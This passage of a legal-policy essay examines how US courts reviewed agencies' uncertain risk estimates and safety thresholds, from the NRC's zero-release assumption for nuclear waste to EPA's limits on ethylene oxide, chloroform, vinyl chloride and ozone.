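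The NRC's predecessor then adopted a rule in 1974 that dealt with the question for all reactors at once. The rule centered on Table S-3, which listed the resources used and the pollution released in fueling a typical 1,000-megawatt plant for a year and disposing of its waste. Licensing boards were to put the table into each plant's environmental statement without discussing those effects further. The first version had no entry for the longest-lived solid wastes after burial, because the staff expected engineers to find a way to isolate them. A later version listed 11 million curies (a unit of radioactivity) per plant per year, with the note "Buried at Federal Repository." The NRC expected the government to seal this waste in beds of salt several hundred meters underground and counted all releases after sealing as zero. The government had not built such a repository or chosen a site for one.

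The D.C. Circuit set aside this part of the rule in 1976. Judge Bazelon objected that it depended on a few reassurances from a staff member whom nobody had cross-examined. In *Vermont Yankee* (1978), the Supreme Court rejected his demand for extra procedure but left open whether the evidence supported the zero, and sent the case back for an answer. Meanwhile, the NRC held more hearings and expanded its studies. It kept the zero in the final rule, in 1979, but admitted that the assumption was uncertain and called the evidence for finding a suitable site "tentative but favorable."

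### Bazelon's objection

In *Natural Resources Defense Council, Inc. v. United States Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1982), the D.C. Circuit struck the rule down again, 2-1. Bazelon considered two ways of reading the zero-release assumption and rejected both.

If the zero was a finding of fact, he thought it was plainly wrong. He wrote that NEPA lets an agency leave out an effect only if there is no significant risk of it, not merely because it is unlikely. Otherwise an agency could avoid disclosing any uncertainty by predicting that the harm will not happen. Government geologists had testified to technical doubts about storage, and a federal review group had reported that zero release "cannot be assured." The NRC itself conceded doubts about whether anyone would find a site and whether the site would work.

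The zero could also be a way to divide the work, in which the NRC considers the risk once and tells its licensing boards not to consider it again. Bazelon thought this reading likelier, and he agreed that an agency may settle common questions in a single rule. But the answer still has to influence the decisions that follow. As he saw it, the NRC had described the uncertainties and then told the boards to use zero, without finding either that the risk was insignificant or that the benefits of nuclear power outweighed it. If a plant's benefits barely exceeded its costs, the board would therefore approve it as if the risk did not exist.

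Bazelon accepted the same table's different treatment of uncertainty about radioactive gases. The NRC had assumed that all the tritium, krypton-85 and carbon-14 in the spent fuel would escape. This assumption is conservative, meaning it was chosen so that any error overstates the danger. A board that finds a plant worthwhile even on that assumption has fully accounted for the uncertainty.

### The Supreme Court's three reasons

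In *Baltimore Gas & Electric Co. v. NRDC* (1983), the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously reversed, with Justice Lewis Powell taking no part. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor agreed with Bazelon that an agency must let significant risks influence its decisions, but disagreed with him about what the NRC had decided. She read it as having found that the uncertainty was too small to change the outcome of any individual license. That reading was generous. In the passage that both courts quoted at length, the NRC wrote that licensing boards would gain nothing by weighing the uncertainties repeatedly, and that the probabilities favored safe storage, but it did not say there that the uncertainties could never change a decision.

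O'Connor then asked whether that finding was arbitrary and gave three reasons why it was not. The first was the figure's limited purpose. Boards used it when they licensed individual reactors. Nobody was using it to choose a burial site or disposal method, and the NRC had opened a separate "waste confidence" proceeding on whether safe disposal would be possible. O'Connor also gave weight to the views of two commissioners who were unhappy with the zero. One of them, Victor Gilinsky, thought the NRC should ask openly whether to license any reactors given the waste problem, instead of hiding its answer behind a table of numbers. But he still found it "virtually inconceivable" that the table should affect the decision on a single license.

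Her next reason was that the zero was one figure in a table that was conservative overall. Besides assuming that all the gases would escape, the NRC had overestimated the fuel a reactor uses and underestimated both the electricity it produces and the efficiency of its filters. O'Connor thought the NRC could reasonably let an overestimate of releases before sealing offset a possible underestimate afterward. This makes sense if a board needs only a total for the plant's environmental costs, but it is less convincing as an argument about the buried waste. The gases would escape within the first 6 to 20 years, while the solids would remain toxic for thousands of centuries, and O'Connor cited no calculation showing that the overestimate was large enough to offset the possible underestimate.

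Finally, the NRC was making predictions within its expertise "at the frontiers of science," and O'Connor wrote that a court reviewing such predictions must generally be "at its most deferential." Agencies' lawyers like to quote this sentence without the two reasons that precede it in the opinion, both of which depended on the details of this table.

In *Baltimore Gas and Electric Co. v. Natural Resources Defense Council, Inc.* (1983), the NRC had found that the probabilities favored zero release. NRDC had not contested that finding, no other party seriously challenged it, and the D.C. Circuit had not ruled on it. According to the transcript of the Supreme Court argument, Justice O'Connor asked NRDC's lawyer, Timothy Atkeson, whether the NRC had considered the relevant evidence. "I think on the whole, yes," he replied, adding that it had identified all the major areas of uncertainty. He objected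 that the NRC had then kept them out of the table. The Justices therefore never had to decide whether the evidence could support a low probability that the other side disputed. An agency defending a disputed estimate can cite *Baltimore Gas* for deference, but the case does not show that a court would uphold the estimate.

### What the record held

The record contained more than 1,100 pages of prepared testimony, several hundred pages of answers to written questions, 1,200 pages of oral hearings, a 137-page report by the hearing board and three staff studies. O'Connor called the volume impressive, but considered it far more important that the NRC had digested the material and published a short summary of how storage might fail and why this was unlikely.

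The staff admitted that nobody could rigorously verify a prediction about risks so far in the future. Instead, they listed the events that could breach a repository, estimated how often each would happen, and calculated the consequences.

| Event | What the staff concluded |
|---|---|
| A meteor large enough to damage the repository | Strikes a given square kilometer once in 50 trillion years |
| A geologic fault through the Delaware Basin in New Mexico, a possible site | Once in 25 billion years |
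| A 50-megaton nuclear weapon exploding on the surface | Would not breach the repository |
| Heat from the waste itself | Could cause damage, but spacing the waste more widely would reduce the problem |
| Water carrying waste out of a failed repository | Insignificant consequences, according to a model of the water's flow |

Over 250,000 years, these rates imply a chance of about 1 in 200 million that a meteor hits a one-square-kilometer site, and about 1 in 100,000 that a fault opens through the basin. The staff defined risk as probability times consequence and concluded that the long-term risk would be small, because all but the most improbable events would have small consequences.

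At oral argument, the government's lawyer, David Strauss, described some of those consequences. A meteorite a mile and a quarter across would contaminate the land for about 11 miles around. He estimated that one would hit the repository once in ten trillion years, which would match the staff's figure if the repository covered five square kilometers. He said groundwater was the more likely route for radiation to escape, but it moves so slowly that the most exposed person would receive only about as much radiation as people get from the air and soil.

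Nobody had observed a repository failing, but scientists knew a good deal about the physical events that might make one fail. They could estimate how often meteors strike and how water moves through rock. O'Connor reported no comparable rate for human behavior, such as people digging into the site or the government never building a repository. Many of the ways an advanced AI model might cause a catastrophe also depend on what people do, and a regulator could not estimate their likelihood from physical data of this kind.

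McChesney (1983), in *Vermont Yankee Revisited*, found it troubling that the NRC could apparently treat such large uncertainties so briefly. But McChesney thought that Bazelon's approach came close to dictating the substance of the decision, and that the Supreme Court probably had no other choice. McChesney also expected the NRC to examine long-term storage more fully in other proceedings, and the NRC eventually lost in one of them.

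### *New York v. NRC*

In the first waste confidence decision, in 1984, the NRC predicted that a repository would be available by 2007 to 2009. In 1990 it changed this to 2025. In 2010, after spending twenty years preparing a site at Yucca Mountain in Nevada, the Department of Energy withdrew its application to build there. Later that year the NRC replaced the date with the words "when necessary." It also found that spent fuel could stay at the plants safely for sixty years after their licenses expired, up from thirty. Most of this fuel sits in deep pools of water, which cool it and shield workers from the radiation.

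Four states, an Indian community and several environmental groups sued. NEPA lets an agency skip the full environmental statement if a shorter assessment supports a finding of no significant impact, and the NRC said it had made such a finding. In *State of New York v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2012), a unanimous panel of the D.C. Circuit vacated the decision and the accompanying rule. Chief Judge David Sentelle, writing for the panel, quoted the "most deferential" standard from *Baltimore Gas* but concluded that the NRC's analysis was not thorough enough to merit that deference.

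The NRC had found "reasonable assurance" that a repository would open in time. Sentelle did not decide whether that was too optimistic, though he shared the challengers' skepticism. He held that reasonable assurance of success still leaves a real chance of failure, and that the NRC had not examined what would happen in that case, when the fuel would apparently stay at the plants permanently. The NRC pointed to Table S-3, but it had compiled the table assuming there would be a repository, so the table could not show the effects of not having one.

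The NRC had assessed the risk of leaks from the pools by looking at past leaks, which had done negligible near-term harm to health. Sentelle replied that the agency was approving thirty more years of storage and had to study those years. He said the earlier leaks might have been harmless because of where they happened, or through "sheer luck." He also dismissed the NRC's reliance on its own inspections as an argument that leaks would not occur because the NRC was "on duty."

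Of the three issues, fires came closest to a dispute about catastrophic risk. If a pool loses its water, the exposed fuel can catch fire. The NRC had studied the probability carefully and found it very low, but it had not examined the consequences. The challengers argued that any risk above "remote and speculative" required a full environmental statement. Sentelle rejected both positions. An agency may ignore the consequences only if the probability is effectively zero. Otherwise it must "put the weights on both sides of the scale" by considering both probability and consequences. It may then still conclude that the expected harm is insignificant, and judges would give that conclusion considerable deference.

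The 2012 decision is compatible with *Baltimore Gas*, where the staff had modeled what would happen if a repository failed. The purpose of the prediction had changed, however. In 1983 the Court could say that the NRC was considering the larger question of disposal in another proceeding. By 2012 the challengers were attacking the result of that proceeding, and no other proceeding remained to address the question.

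The NRC then wrote a full environmental statement covering all plants, including what would happen if no repository ever opened. Many of the same parties sued again. In *State of New York v. U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2016), the D.C. Circuit ruled for the agency, in another opinion by Sentelle. NRDC complained that the NRC had not quantified the probability of never finding a site. The NRC's regulations require it to quantify factors as far as practicable and to discuss the rest in words, which it had done. Sentelle noted that NRDC had not shown how the NRC could assess the probability better.

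The states argued, correctly, that the NRC had not used worst-case figures for fires and leaks. Its earthquake data covered about 70% of reactor sites. Its figures on fires came from two plants, one with 300 people per square mile nearby and the other with 860, and it admitted that an accident at a more crowded site could be worse. The court accepted the analysis anyway. The 2012 opinion had mentioned conservative assumptions as a point in the NRC's favor, but Sentelle now wrote that they were not essential. The NRC had explained which conditions would make the risk higher or lower than at the two plants, and anyone who thought a particular plant was different could ask for a waiver of the rule when that plant came up for licensing.

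The court also upheld three assumptions about the distant future:

- Plant owners will empty the pools within sixty years after a reactor closes. NRC rules already required this, and storage in pools costs more to run than storage in dry casks.
- Someone will replace the dry casks every hundred years. The NRC considered this conservative, because the casks deteriorate slowly and should last longer.
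- Institutions will keep control of the fuel forever. The NRC conceded that a loss of control would be "catastrophic" but called the probability "remote," since the sites are highly visible and the government is unlikely to abandon them.

The third assumption, that some authority will guard the casks for thousands of years, has the weakest support. It is at least as bold as the claim that the government will build a repository "when necessary." The court probably upheld it because the NRC had stated how bad a failure would be and given reasons for thinking it unlikely. The court also called the assumption "necessary" because it made the foreseeable effects easier to assess, which is a practical reason for making the assumption but not evidence that it is true.

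### Probabilities that resist calculation

Pacific Gas and Electric wanted to store spent fuel in casks at its Diablo Canyon plant in California. In 2002 a local group, San Luis Obispo Mothers for Peace, and others asked the NRC to consider the environmental effects of a terrorist attack on the site. The NRC refused on four grounds. It said that an attack was too far removed from the expected results of granting a license, and that any analysis would probably be meaningless because nobody could determine the risk. It also said that NEPA does not require an agency to study the worst case, and that a public process was the wrong place to discuss security.

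In *San Luis Obispo Mothers for Peace v. NRC* (2006), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, held that these grounds did not justify the refusal, either separately or together. JURIST's *Appeals court rules nuclear plant expansion must be weighed for terror risk* (2006) reports that the court found it inconsistent to call an attack "remote and highly speculative" while conducting a "top to bottom" review of security against one. The court also held that the NRC did not need a numerical probability to study the likely forms of attack, the site's weak points and the resulting damage. The company asked the Supreme Court to hear the case. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Pacific Gas & Elec. Co. v. San Luis Obispo Mothers for Peace* lists, as one of the questions, whether the NRC must consider a risk that is "not sufficiently quantifiable to be meaningful." The Court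 declined to hear the case.

The NRC got little deference because it had taken the legal position that NEPA never requires an agency to consider attacks and had made no technical finding about them. The Ninth Circuit upheld agencies that did consider attacks. In *San Luis Obispo Mothers v. NRC*, Thomas (2011), writing for the court, rejected a challenge to the adequacy of the NRC's supplementary assessment for Diablo Canyon. In *SDNBCC v. USDOD* (2016), the court upheld the Navy's assessment of a complex in downtown San Diego. According to the law firm Perkins Coie, the Navy had concluded that an attack was too speculative to need analysis because it knew of no specific threat to the complex or its location. An agency can therefore still call an attack remote if it gives reasons that apply to the site.

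The Third Circuit took the opposite view in 2009. New Jersey wanted the NRC to study an aircraft attack before renewing the Oyster Creek plant's license for twenty years. The court refused for two independent reasons, in an opinion that an industry lawyer later forwarded to the NRC's licensing judges for Yucca Mountain (Bauser, 2009, *Recent Court of Appeals Decision*). It held that renewing a license is not a close enough cause of a terrorist attack for NEPA to apply. It also held that the NRC had already considered the effects of an attack. The NRC had concluded that sabotage would release no more radiation than a severe accident starting inside the plant, which it had studied, and New Jersey had offered no evidence to the contrary.

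*NEPA and terrorism* (2009), a commentary on the law blog Legal Planet, called the ruling on causation troubling because the court had not considered NEPA's purposes. The court's other ground, the comparison with an accident, is better. It also makes the conflict between the two courts narrower than it looks, since the NRC's four grounds in the Diablo Canyon case included no such comparison. The comparison helps an agency that cannot estimate a probability, because it at least sets an upper limit on the damage. It does not limit the risk, because if attacks are more likely than accidents, the expected harm from attacks is greater even when each one does the same damage. The NRC admitted that it could not accurately quantify the threat and said only that it did not reasonably expect sabotage.

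### How far *Seven County* reaches

All of these were NEPA cases, and in 2025 the Supreme Court told judges to be more deferential in such cases. Justice Kavanaugh, who had sat on the panel that ruled for the NRC in 2016, wrote the majority opinion in *Seven County*, the Utah railroad case. Columbia Law School's commentary *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition* describes how the decision went beyond earlier law. *Baltimore Gas* had already called for extra deference to scientific and predictive judgments, but the *Seven County* majority required "substantial deference" to nearly every choice an agency makes in an environmental statement, including its scope, its level of detail and the alternatives it covers. Three Justices reached the same result without relying on deference, reasoning that the railroad board had no authority to reject the line over the oil drilling and refining it might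 encourage.

A regulator that sets a safety limit would like the same deference, but the majority's reasoning makes this difficult to claim because it depends on NEPA being "purely procedural." Under NEPA, a gap in an environmental statement therefore matters only if it makes the final decision unreasonable. A statute that requires an agency to keep a risk below some level dictates part of the outcome, so a gap in the analysis may mean that the agency has not done what Congress required. Columbia Law School's commentary argues that ordinary arbitrary-and-capricious review should still apply where a flaw affects the agency's duties under the statute that governs its decision. That seems right, although the majority's impatience with litigation may lead lower courts to defer more broadly.

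Deference to scientific predictions extends beyond NEPA. In *Baltimore Gas*, O'Connor applied the APA as well as NEPA, and she supported the "most deferential" sentence by citing the lead opinion in the *Benzene* case, which concerned a workplace safety limit. A regulator defending a limit can therefore cite that sentence without relying on *Seven County*. The sentence may not be enough, however, since the same Court still demanded a better explanation from NHTSA in *State Farm*.

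### When an uncertain assumption survives

Agencies have won in court with assumptions that nobody could verify, some of them bold. The clearest difference between the wins and the losses is whether the agency examined the consequences of being wrong. The NRC won in 1983 after examining the consequences of a failed repository, and in 2016 after examining those of permanent storage at the plants. It lost in 2006 when it had not examined the consequences of an attack on Diablo Canyon, and in 2012 when it had not examined those of pool fires. An agency can skip this step if the danger is so improbable that it can treat the probability as zero, but it must explain why, as the Navy did in San Diego.

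The agency can describe the probability in words rather than numbers, at least where nobody can show it a better method. But its reasons have to concern the future period and the activity it is approving. Neither a clean history nor a promise to keep watch is enough. The agency also has to admit the uncertainty and explain why it would not change the decision.

Other conditions have helped without being strictly required. An assumption is easier to defend if it has a limited role, if conservative assumptions elsewhere offset it, or if people can reopen the question later in a particular case. It is easiest to defend when the other side has no evidence against it, as in *Baltimore Gas* and at Oyster Creek. These conditions are harder to meet when an agency sets a risk threshold, because the uncertain estimate may be the main reason for the rule and companies that stand to lose money will hire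 experts to dispute it.

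## Supporting the risk estimate and the place where the line is drawn

In *Baltimore Gas*, the challengers barely disputed the probabilities, but a company facing an expensive safety limit will usually dispute everything it can, including the data, the calculations and the choice of that limit over a looser one. The agency then has to explain how it got from the evidence to a probability of harm, and why it set the limit where it did and not somewhat higher or lower. Judges mostly defer to agencies on both points, but agencies have lost on each.

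### From data to a probability

Most of the cases involve chemicals that may cause cancer. Rosenthal, Gray and Graham, in *Legislating Acceptable Cancer Risk from Exposure to Toxic Chemicals*, divide a risk assessment into four stages. The agency asks whether the chemical causes harm, how the harm increases with the dose, and how much of the chemical reaches people. It then combines the answers into an estimate of risk. In the simplest version, it multiplies people's exposure by the added risk per unit of exposure. If breathing one unit over a lifetime causes 2 extra cancers per 10,000 people, and a factory's neighbors breathe half a unit, their added risk is 1 in 10,000.

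The extra risk per unit is usually the hardest part to estimate, because people encounter most chemicals in small amounts and the evidence comes from large ones. Toxicologists expose rats or mice to high doses. As Davis explains, these experiments give fairly precise results for the animals but are harder to apply to humans. Epidemiologists study people, often workers, but can rarely establish the exact dose. Either way, the agency must extend the results to doses at which nobody has measured an effect. Agencies often do this by drawing a straight line from the observed doses down to zero, which implies that every dose carries some risk. The alternative is to assume that the chemical causes no cancer below a certain dose.

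McGarity and Wagner's *Legal Aspects of the Regulatory Use of Environmental Modeling* reviews thirty years of lawsuits over EPA's models. It describes a model as data plus assumed relationships that turn the data into a prediction. Good studies are scarce, so many of these relationships come from untested theory or policy, as the straight line often does. Opponents can argue that the data are unrepresentative or outdated, that evidence contradicts an assumption, or that a general model does not suit the particular place or activity. McGarity and Wagner found that judges tolerate simplifications and imperfect data if the agency explains them.

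### The foam insulation ban

Urea-formaldehyde foam was a cheap way to insulate the walls of existing houses, but it gave off formaldehyde gas. In 1982, after a six-year investigation, the Consumer Product Safety Commission banned the foam in homes and schools because it found unreasonable risks of cancer and irritation. The Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, vacated the ban in *Gulf South Insulation v. United States Consumer Product Safety Commission* (1983).

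The Commission had estimated the cancer risk with a computer model called Global 79. It used measurements from 1,164 insulated homes to determine how much formaldehyde people breathed, and a single experiment to determine how formaldehyde causes cancer. In the experiment, 240 rats breathed air containing an average of 14.3 parts per million (ppm) of formaldehyde, six hours a day, five days a week. After two years, 103 of them had nasal cancer. The insulated homes averaged 0.08 ppm over nine years, so the Commission was extrapolating to a level almost 180 times lower. Using the model, it estimated that living in such a home for nine years added a cancer risk of between 0 and 51 in a million.

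The court considered both sets of data inadequate. The model was supposed to predict the risk in an average home, but 827 of the 1,164 homes belonged to people who had complained about the foam. The Commission did not explain why it relied on those homes or why it had not tested a random sample. A Canadian government study that the industry cited suggests how much the choice of homes can matter:

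| Homes in the Canadian study | Average formaldehyde |
|---|---|
| 1,146 homes with the foam that were the subject of inquiries | 0.054 ppm |
| 651 homes with the foam, chosen at random | 0.040 ppm |
| 378 homes without the foam | 0.034 ppm |

By these averages, the foam added 0.020 ppm in the homes people had asked about, but only 0.006 ppm in the randomly chosen ones. The Commission objected that the study ignored the foam's age, even though foam gives off less gas over time. The court accepted this objection and agreed that the foam raised formaldehyde levels appreciably, but it held that a precise estimate required better data.

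The court also thought that a precise estimate should not depend on one experiment with 240 rats. It reasoned that if 20 more or 20 fewer rats had developed cancer, the predicted risk would have changed drastically. This reasoning is less convincing, because on a simple straight-line extrapolation, 20 rats would change the estimate by about a fifth. That is small compared with the uncertainty in extrapolating from 14.3 ppm to 0.08 ppm and from rats to people, which the court mentioned mainly in a footnote. The industry's evidence was not strong either. It cited eleven studies of about 10,000 workers in all, none of which found a statistically significant increase in cancer. But a risk of 51 in a million would produce only about half an extra case among 10,000 people, and the court acknowledged that the studies would probably miss such a small effect.

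The irritation finding had a different weakness. A committee of the National Academy of Sciences had concluded that somewhat less than 20% of healthy adults might react to formaldehyde at 0.25 ppm. The court called this "worth exactly nothing." Homes with the foam had levels much lower than 0.25 ppm, except in the first few months after installation, and the committee had not said whether the reactions would be mild or severe. The Commission needed to show, at least in general terms, how likely people were to become ill at the levels actually found in these homes.

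The CPSC asked the court to rehear the case, citing factual and legal errors, but the ban never came back.

### Whether "substantial evidence" made the difference

The Consumer Product Safety Act requires substantial evidence for such a ban. The Fifth Circuit took this to mean that Congress wanted judges to look harder than they would under arbitrary-and-capricious review. The D.C. Circuit applied the same standard in *Public Citizen Health Research Group v. Tyson* (1986) but reached a different result. The case concerned a workplace limit for ethylene oxide, a gas that hospitals use to sterilize instruments. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) had also put the results of an animal study into a mathematical model. The court upheld the model and the long-term exposure limit. It accepted that individual studies might be flawed, but concluded that together they supported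 OSHA's finding of a significant risk. It had taken the same approach in the leaded gasoline case, where it did not require one decisive study.

The words "substantial evidence" therefore do not by themselves explain the result in *Gulf South*. OSHA had more kinds of evidence supporting the same conclusion, and the Fifth Circuit was also less willing to trust an agency's model. The product safety act also required the Commission to show that the risk was unreasonable, which meant weighing the likelihood and severity of injuries against the harm a ban would do to manufacturers and consumers. McGarity and Wagner rely sparingly on cases about the Commission and OSHA because both agencies arguably have to provide more support for their models than EPA does.

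The standard may have mattered more to the court's complaint that the Commission had not tested randomly chosen homes. In *FCC v. Prometheus Radio Project* (2021), the Supreme Court held that the APA does not generally require agencies to conduct or commission their own studies. The Federal Communications Commission had relaxed its limits on owning several newspapers and broadcast stations in the same market. An appeals court blocked the change because the agency had poor data on how the change would affect ownership by women and minorities. The Supreme Court unanimously reversed. The agency had asked the public for better data and received little, and the Justices found that it had reasonably predicted from the available evidence that the change would do no harm. Justice Kavanaugh wrote that the APA standard requires a decision to be "reasonable and reasonably explained."

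*Prometheus* helps an agency that has little data, but it would not have saved the whole foam ban. The Consumer Product Safety Commission had treated complaint homes as average homes without giving a reason, and judges can object to that under either standard. The communications agency was also in a different position, because it was removing restrictions and had received little evidence that this would do harm. An agency that must find a danger before it can act cannot make that finding merely by pointing out that others have no data either.

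### Ethylene oxide and a model that survived

The D.C. Circuit heard another case about ethylene oxide almost forty years after *Tyson*. In 2020 EPA tightened its limits on emissions from plants that make antifreeze, plastics, adhesives and other products. It had estimated that the most exposed people living nearby faced a lifetime cancer risk four times higher than it generally considers acceptable. In *Huntsman Petrochemical LLC v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2024), the court rejected a challenge to that estimate by a chemical company and two trade associations.

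EPA had worked on its estimate of ethylene oxide's potency from 1998 to 2016, with two rounds of public comment and review by its Science Advisory Board, a panel of outside experts. It began with data from a federal study on about 17,000 workers who had used the gas to sterilize equipment, and developed several models of how cancer risk rises with exposure. It chose the model that fit the data best, paying particular attention to low exposures because a plant's neighbors breathe much less of the gas than the workers did. It then used this model to calculate the risk at those low levels.

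The model EPA chose consists of two straight lines joined at a point. The risk rises steeply at low exposures and more slowly after that. Texas's environmental agency had proposed a single line with a shallow slope, which produced a risk about 3,000 times lower. The companies preferred the Texas model and raised many objections to EPA's, including these:

| Objection | EPA's answer |
|---|---|
| The study had few direct measurements of exposure before 1978 | Its researchers could estimate earlier exposures reliably from records of each plant's equipment |
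| EPA chose the model by "simply eyeballing" a graph | EPA also calculated how well each model fit overall, and used the graph to compare the fit at low exposures |
| The model predicted more deaths among the workers than had occurred | Workers tend to be healthier than the general population. Texas had allowed for a difference of 15% to 16%, but the data indicated 22% to 28% |
| Studies of smokers, who also inhale the gas, found no link to lymphoid cancer | Smoke contains other carcinogens, and the studies did not separate their effects |

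The judges examined each step of EPA's analysis but did not try to decide which model was right. They said they owed EPA an "extreme degree of deference" on scientific questions and would reject a model only if it had no rational relationship to the data. They acknowledged that the companies' approach might have advantages. But the companies could not identify any objection that EPA had failed to answer, and they had not challenged some of its answers in their opening brief. The companies also said that EPA had miscounted the variables in one of its calculations. EPA defended its method and added that the companies' method would have led it to choose the same model.

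While the case was pending, the companies told the court that *Loper Bright* supported their position, but the court rejected their challenge without discussing *Loper Bright*. As Morgan Lewis' *DC Circuit Makes Clear Loper Bright Did Not End Deference to Agency* (2024) states, courts still defer to an agency's findings of fact.

*Huntsman* is reassuring for regulators, but the court decided only that EPA's reasoning was acceptable, not that its estimate was close to the truth. Two government agencies had studied the same chemical and disagreed by a factor of 3,000. EPA could later change its position, and it seems to be doing so. According to *Comments on EPA's Proposal to Repeal Public Health Regulations for Ethylene Oxide*, by the environmental law group Earthjustice, EPA has proposed to rescind its 2024 standards for the gas and has changed its position on the risk value that the court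 upheld. Earthjustice argues that EPA has not sufficiently explained the change and is ignoring evidence it has already addressed.

### A zero that contradicted the agency's own science

Chlorine kills germs in drinking water, but it also produces small amounts of chloroform, which causes tumors in rodents. The Safe Drinking Water Act requires EPA to set a goal for each contaminant at a level with no known or expected harm to health and an adequate margin of safety. EPA then sets an enforceable limit as close to the goal as feasible. In 1994 EPA proposed a goal of zero for chloroform because it had no evidence of a safe dose, and its policy in such cases was to assume that risk is proportional to dose, even at very low doses.

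By 1998 EPA had better evidence. An expert panel concluded that chloroform causes cancer by damaging cells, which then multiply to repair the damage, and that low doses probably do not have this effect. EPA agreed. It calculated a goal of 600 parts per billion (ppb) based on cancer alone, including a thousandfold margin, and proposed 300 ppb because chloroform can also harm the liver. But its final rule set the goal at zero, even though EPA still called the science behind a safe dose "well founded." EPA wanted to consult its Science Advisory Board before abandoning a long-held policy, but could not finish before a deadline set by Congress.

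In *Chlorine Chemistry Council v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2000), the D.C. Circuit vacated the goal. The Act required EPA to use the best available science, and Judge Stephen Williews wrote that this meant the science available when EPA acted. New findings might always contradict current ones, so that possibility did not allow EPA to disregard its own conclusions. Calling the zero goal an interim measure did not excuse EPA from the requirement. EPA also argued that the goal had no practical effect because the enforceable limit stayed the same, but the court noted that goals can determine how thoroughly companies must clean up polluted sites.

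EPA lost because it had followed its own policy for weighing the evidence, reached a conclusion, and then adopted a number that did not match that conclusion. The court had no general objection to a goal of zero. In 1987 it had upheld an EPA rule that set zero goals for five other chemicals that EPA considered known or probable carcinogens (Environmental Law Reporter, 1987). The industry did not object to the straight-line assumption, as long as EPA used it only when the evidence did not point to something else.

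The opinion also explains how an agency may use uncertainty when choosing a number. EPA was reconsidering how much of people's chloroform exposure comes from drinking water, and a lower share would have reduced the goal from 300 ppb to 70 ppb. Williams wrote that this uncertainty might justify choosing 70, the most cautious number in the range, but not a number outside it. In 2006 EPA set the goal at 70 ppb.

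### "Safe" without being free of risk

Many pollutants have no known safe dose, so the evidence does not show where to draw the line. Vinyl chloride, a gas used to make plastics, is one of them. The Clean Air Act required EPA to limit such pollutants to a level that provides "an ample margin of safety to protect the public health." If every amount carries some risk, that standard could require a limit of zero, which EPA feared would close an entire industry. In 1976 EPA instead required plants to reduce emissions as far as the best available technology allowed.

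EPA had estimated that emissions from uncontrolled plants caused up to 20 cancers a year among the 4.6 million people living nearby. It expected its standard to cut emissions by 95%, which would leave up to about one case a year. But it never said whether it considered that risk acceptable. After a lawsuit, EPA proposed stricter limits in 1977, then withdrew them in 1985 because of cost and the lack of better technology. NRDC sued, arguing that the only permissible limit was zero.

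In *Natural Resources Defense Council, Inc. v. U.S. Environmental Protection Agency* (1987), eleven judges of the D.C. Circuit held that Congress had not required a limit of zero whenever science cannot identify a safe dose. But they also rejected EPA's approach because, as Judge Robert Bork wrote, the agency had replaced a judgment about health with one about technology. EPA's lawyer had admitted at oral argument that if a pollutant was known to cause harm at 100 ppm, and going below 99 ppm would cost far too much, EPA believed it could set the limit at 99 ppm.

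Bork required EPA to make the decision in two steps. First, it had to decide what level is "safe," considering only health. Like the lead opinion in the *Benzene* case, he wrote that safe does not mean free of risk, since people drive cars and breathe city air without thinking either is unsafe. EPA had to make an expert judgment about what risks are acceptable "in the world in which we live." It could then set the standard below the safe level to provide the ample margin, and only at this step could it consider cost and technology.

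The margin is needed partly because the estimates are unreliable. Bork pointed out that a straight line shows a risk at every dose "because of the rules of arithmetic rather than because of any knowledge," and that the real relationship may be quite different. An agency can therefore use a straight-line estimate without assuming it is literally true, and treat doubts about it as a reason to choose a lower limit.

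Travis and Hattemer-Frey (1988), in *Determining an acceptable level of risk*, understood the decision as an order to identify an acceptable level of risk, but Judge Bork did not tell EPA how to find one. In a 1989 rule on benzene emissions, EPA presumed that a lifetime cancer risk of up to about 1 in 10,000 is acceptable for the most exposed person. EPA also considers how many people are exposed and how uncertain the estimate is, then weighs cost and feasibility when it decides how much further to reduce the risk. Congress kept this approach when it rewrote the program in 1990. The risk in *Huntsman* was about 4 in 10,000, four times the presumptive limit.

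The presumption has made EPA's later decisions easier to defend, because the agency can compare each new estimate with a number it has used for decades. The number is a policy judgment, and EPA could not have derived it from the data on vinyl chloride or benzene.

### Choosing between neighboring numbers

After the Supreme Court decided *Whitman* in 2001, the challenges to EPA's 1997 air quality standards went back to the D.C. Circuit. EPA had set a new annual limit of 15 micrograms per cubic meter for fine particles. For ozone, it had replaced a limit of 0.12 ppm averaged over one hour with one of 0.08 ppm averaged over eight hours. EPA believed ozone had no safe level and that fine particles might not have one either. Industry groups and some states argued that EPA therefore had to determine the level at which the risk became acceptable, and that it had not done so.

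The D.C. Circuit upheld EPA's ozone and particulate matter standards in *American Trucking Associations, Inc. v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2002). According to FindLaw's *D.C. Circuit Upholds EPA's Ozone, Particulate Matter Standards*, the court held that EPA did not have to determine a "safe" level for each pollutant and could rely on published studies without obtaining and releasing their underlying data. PFFC's *EPA Wins Big Victory on Particulate Matter and Ozone*, a trade press report, adds that EPA had to give its reasons for choosing a standard but could do so in words, and that it did not need to understand every risk completely before acting.

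EPA's choice of 0.08 ppm for ozone over 0.07 ppm illustrates such reasons. EPA explained that the best-established effects below 0.08 ppm were temporary and reversible, while the evidence for more serious ones was less certain. It noted that 0.07 ppm was closer to the peaks that natural sources sometimes produce, which no state can prevent by regulation. Nobody on its committee of outside scientists had recommended a limit below 0.08 ppm. These reasons all concern health or the pollutant itself, and they explain why EPA stopped at 0.08 ppm, though they don't show that 0.08 ppm is safe or that 0.079 ppm would have been wrong.

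This can be reconciled with the vinyl chloride decision, where EPA had said nothing about whether the remaining risk was acceptable. In 1997, EPA did make a judgment about health, and the industry wanted it to be more precise than the evidence allowed. An agency doesn't have to find the exact point at which a risk becomes acceptable, but it must explain why it can accept the risk that remains at the number it chose. Environmental groups in the 2002 case argued that the daily limit for fine particles was too weak, and they lost as well. The court was deferential enough that it would probably have upheld a somewhat different number too. EPA has since lowered the annual limit for fine particles twice, most recently to the level that the court upheld in the *Kentucky* case.

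An agency can also have good reasons to keep an old number. In *City of Waukesha v. EPA* (2003), the D.C. Circuit upheld drinking water limits for some radioactive substances that EPA had first set in 1976, based on studies that had since become outdated. Newer studies suggested different limits, but those would have weakened the existing protection, which Congress had prohibited in 1996.

### Numbers with no link to risk

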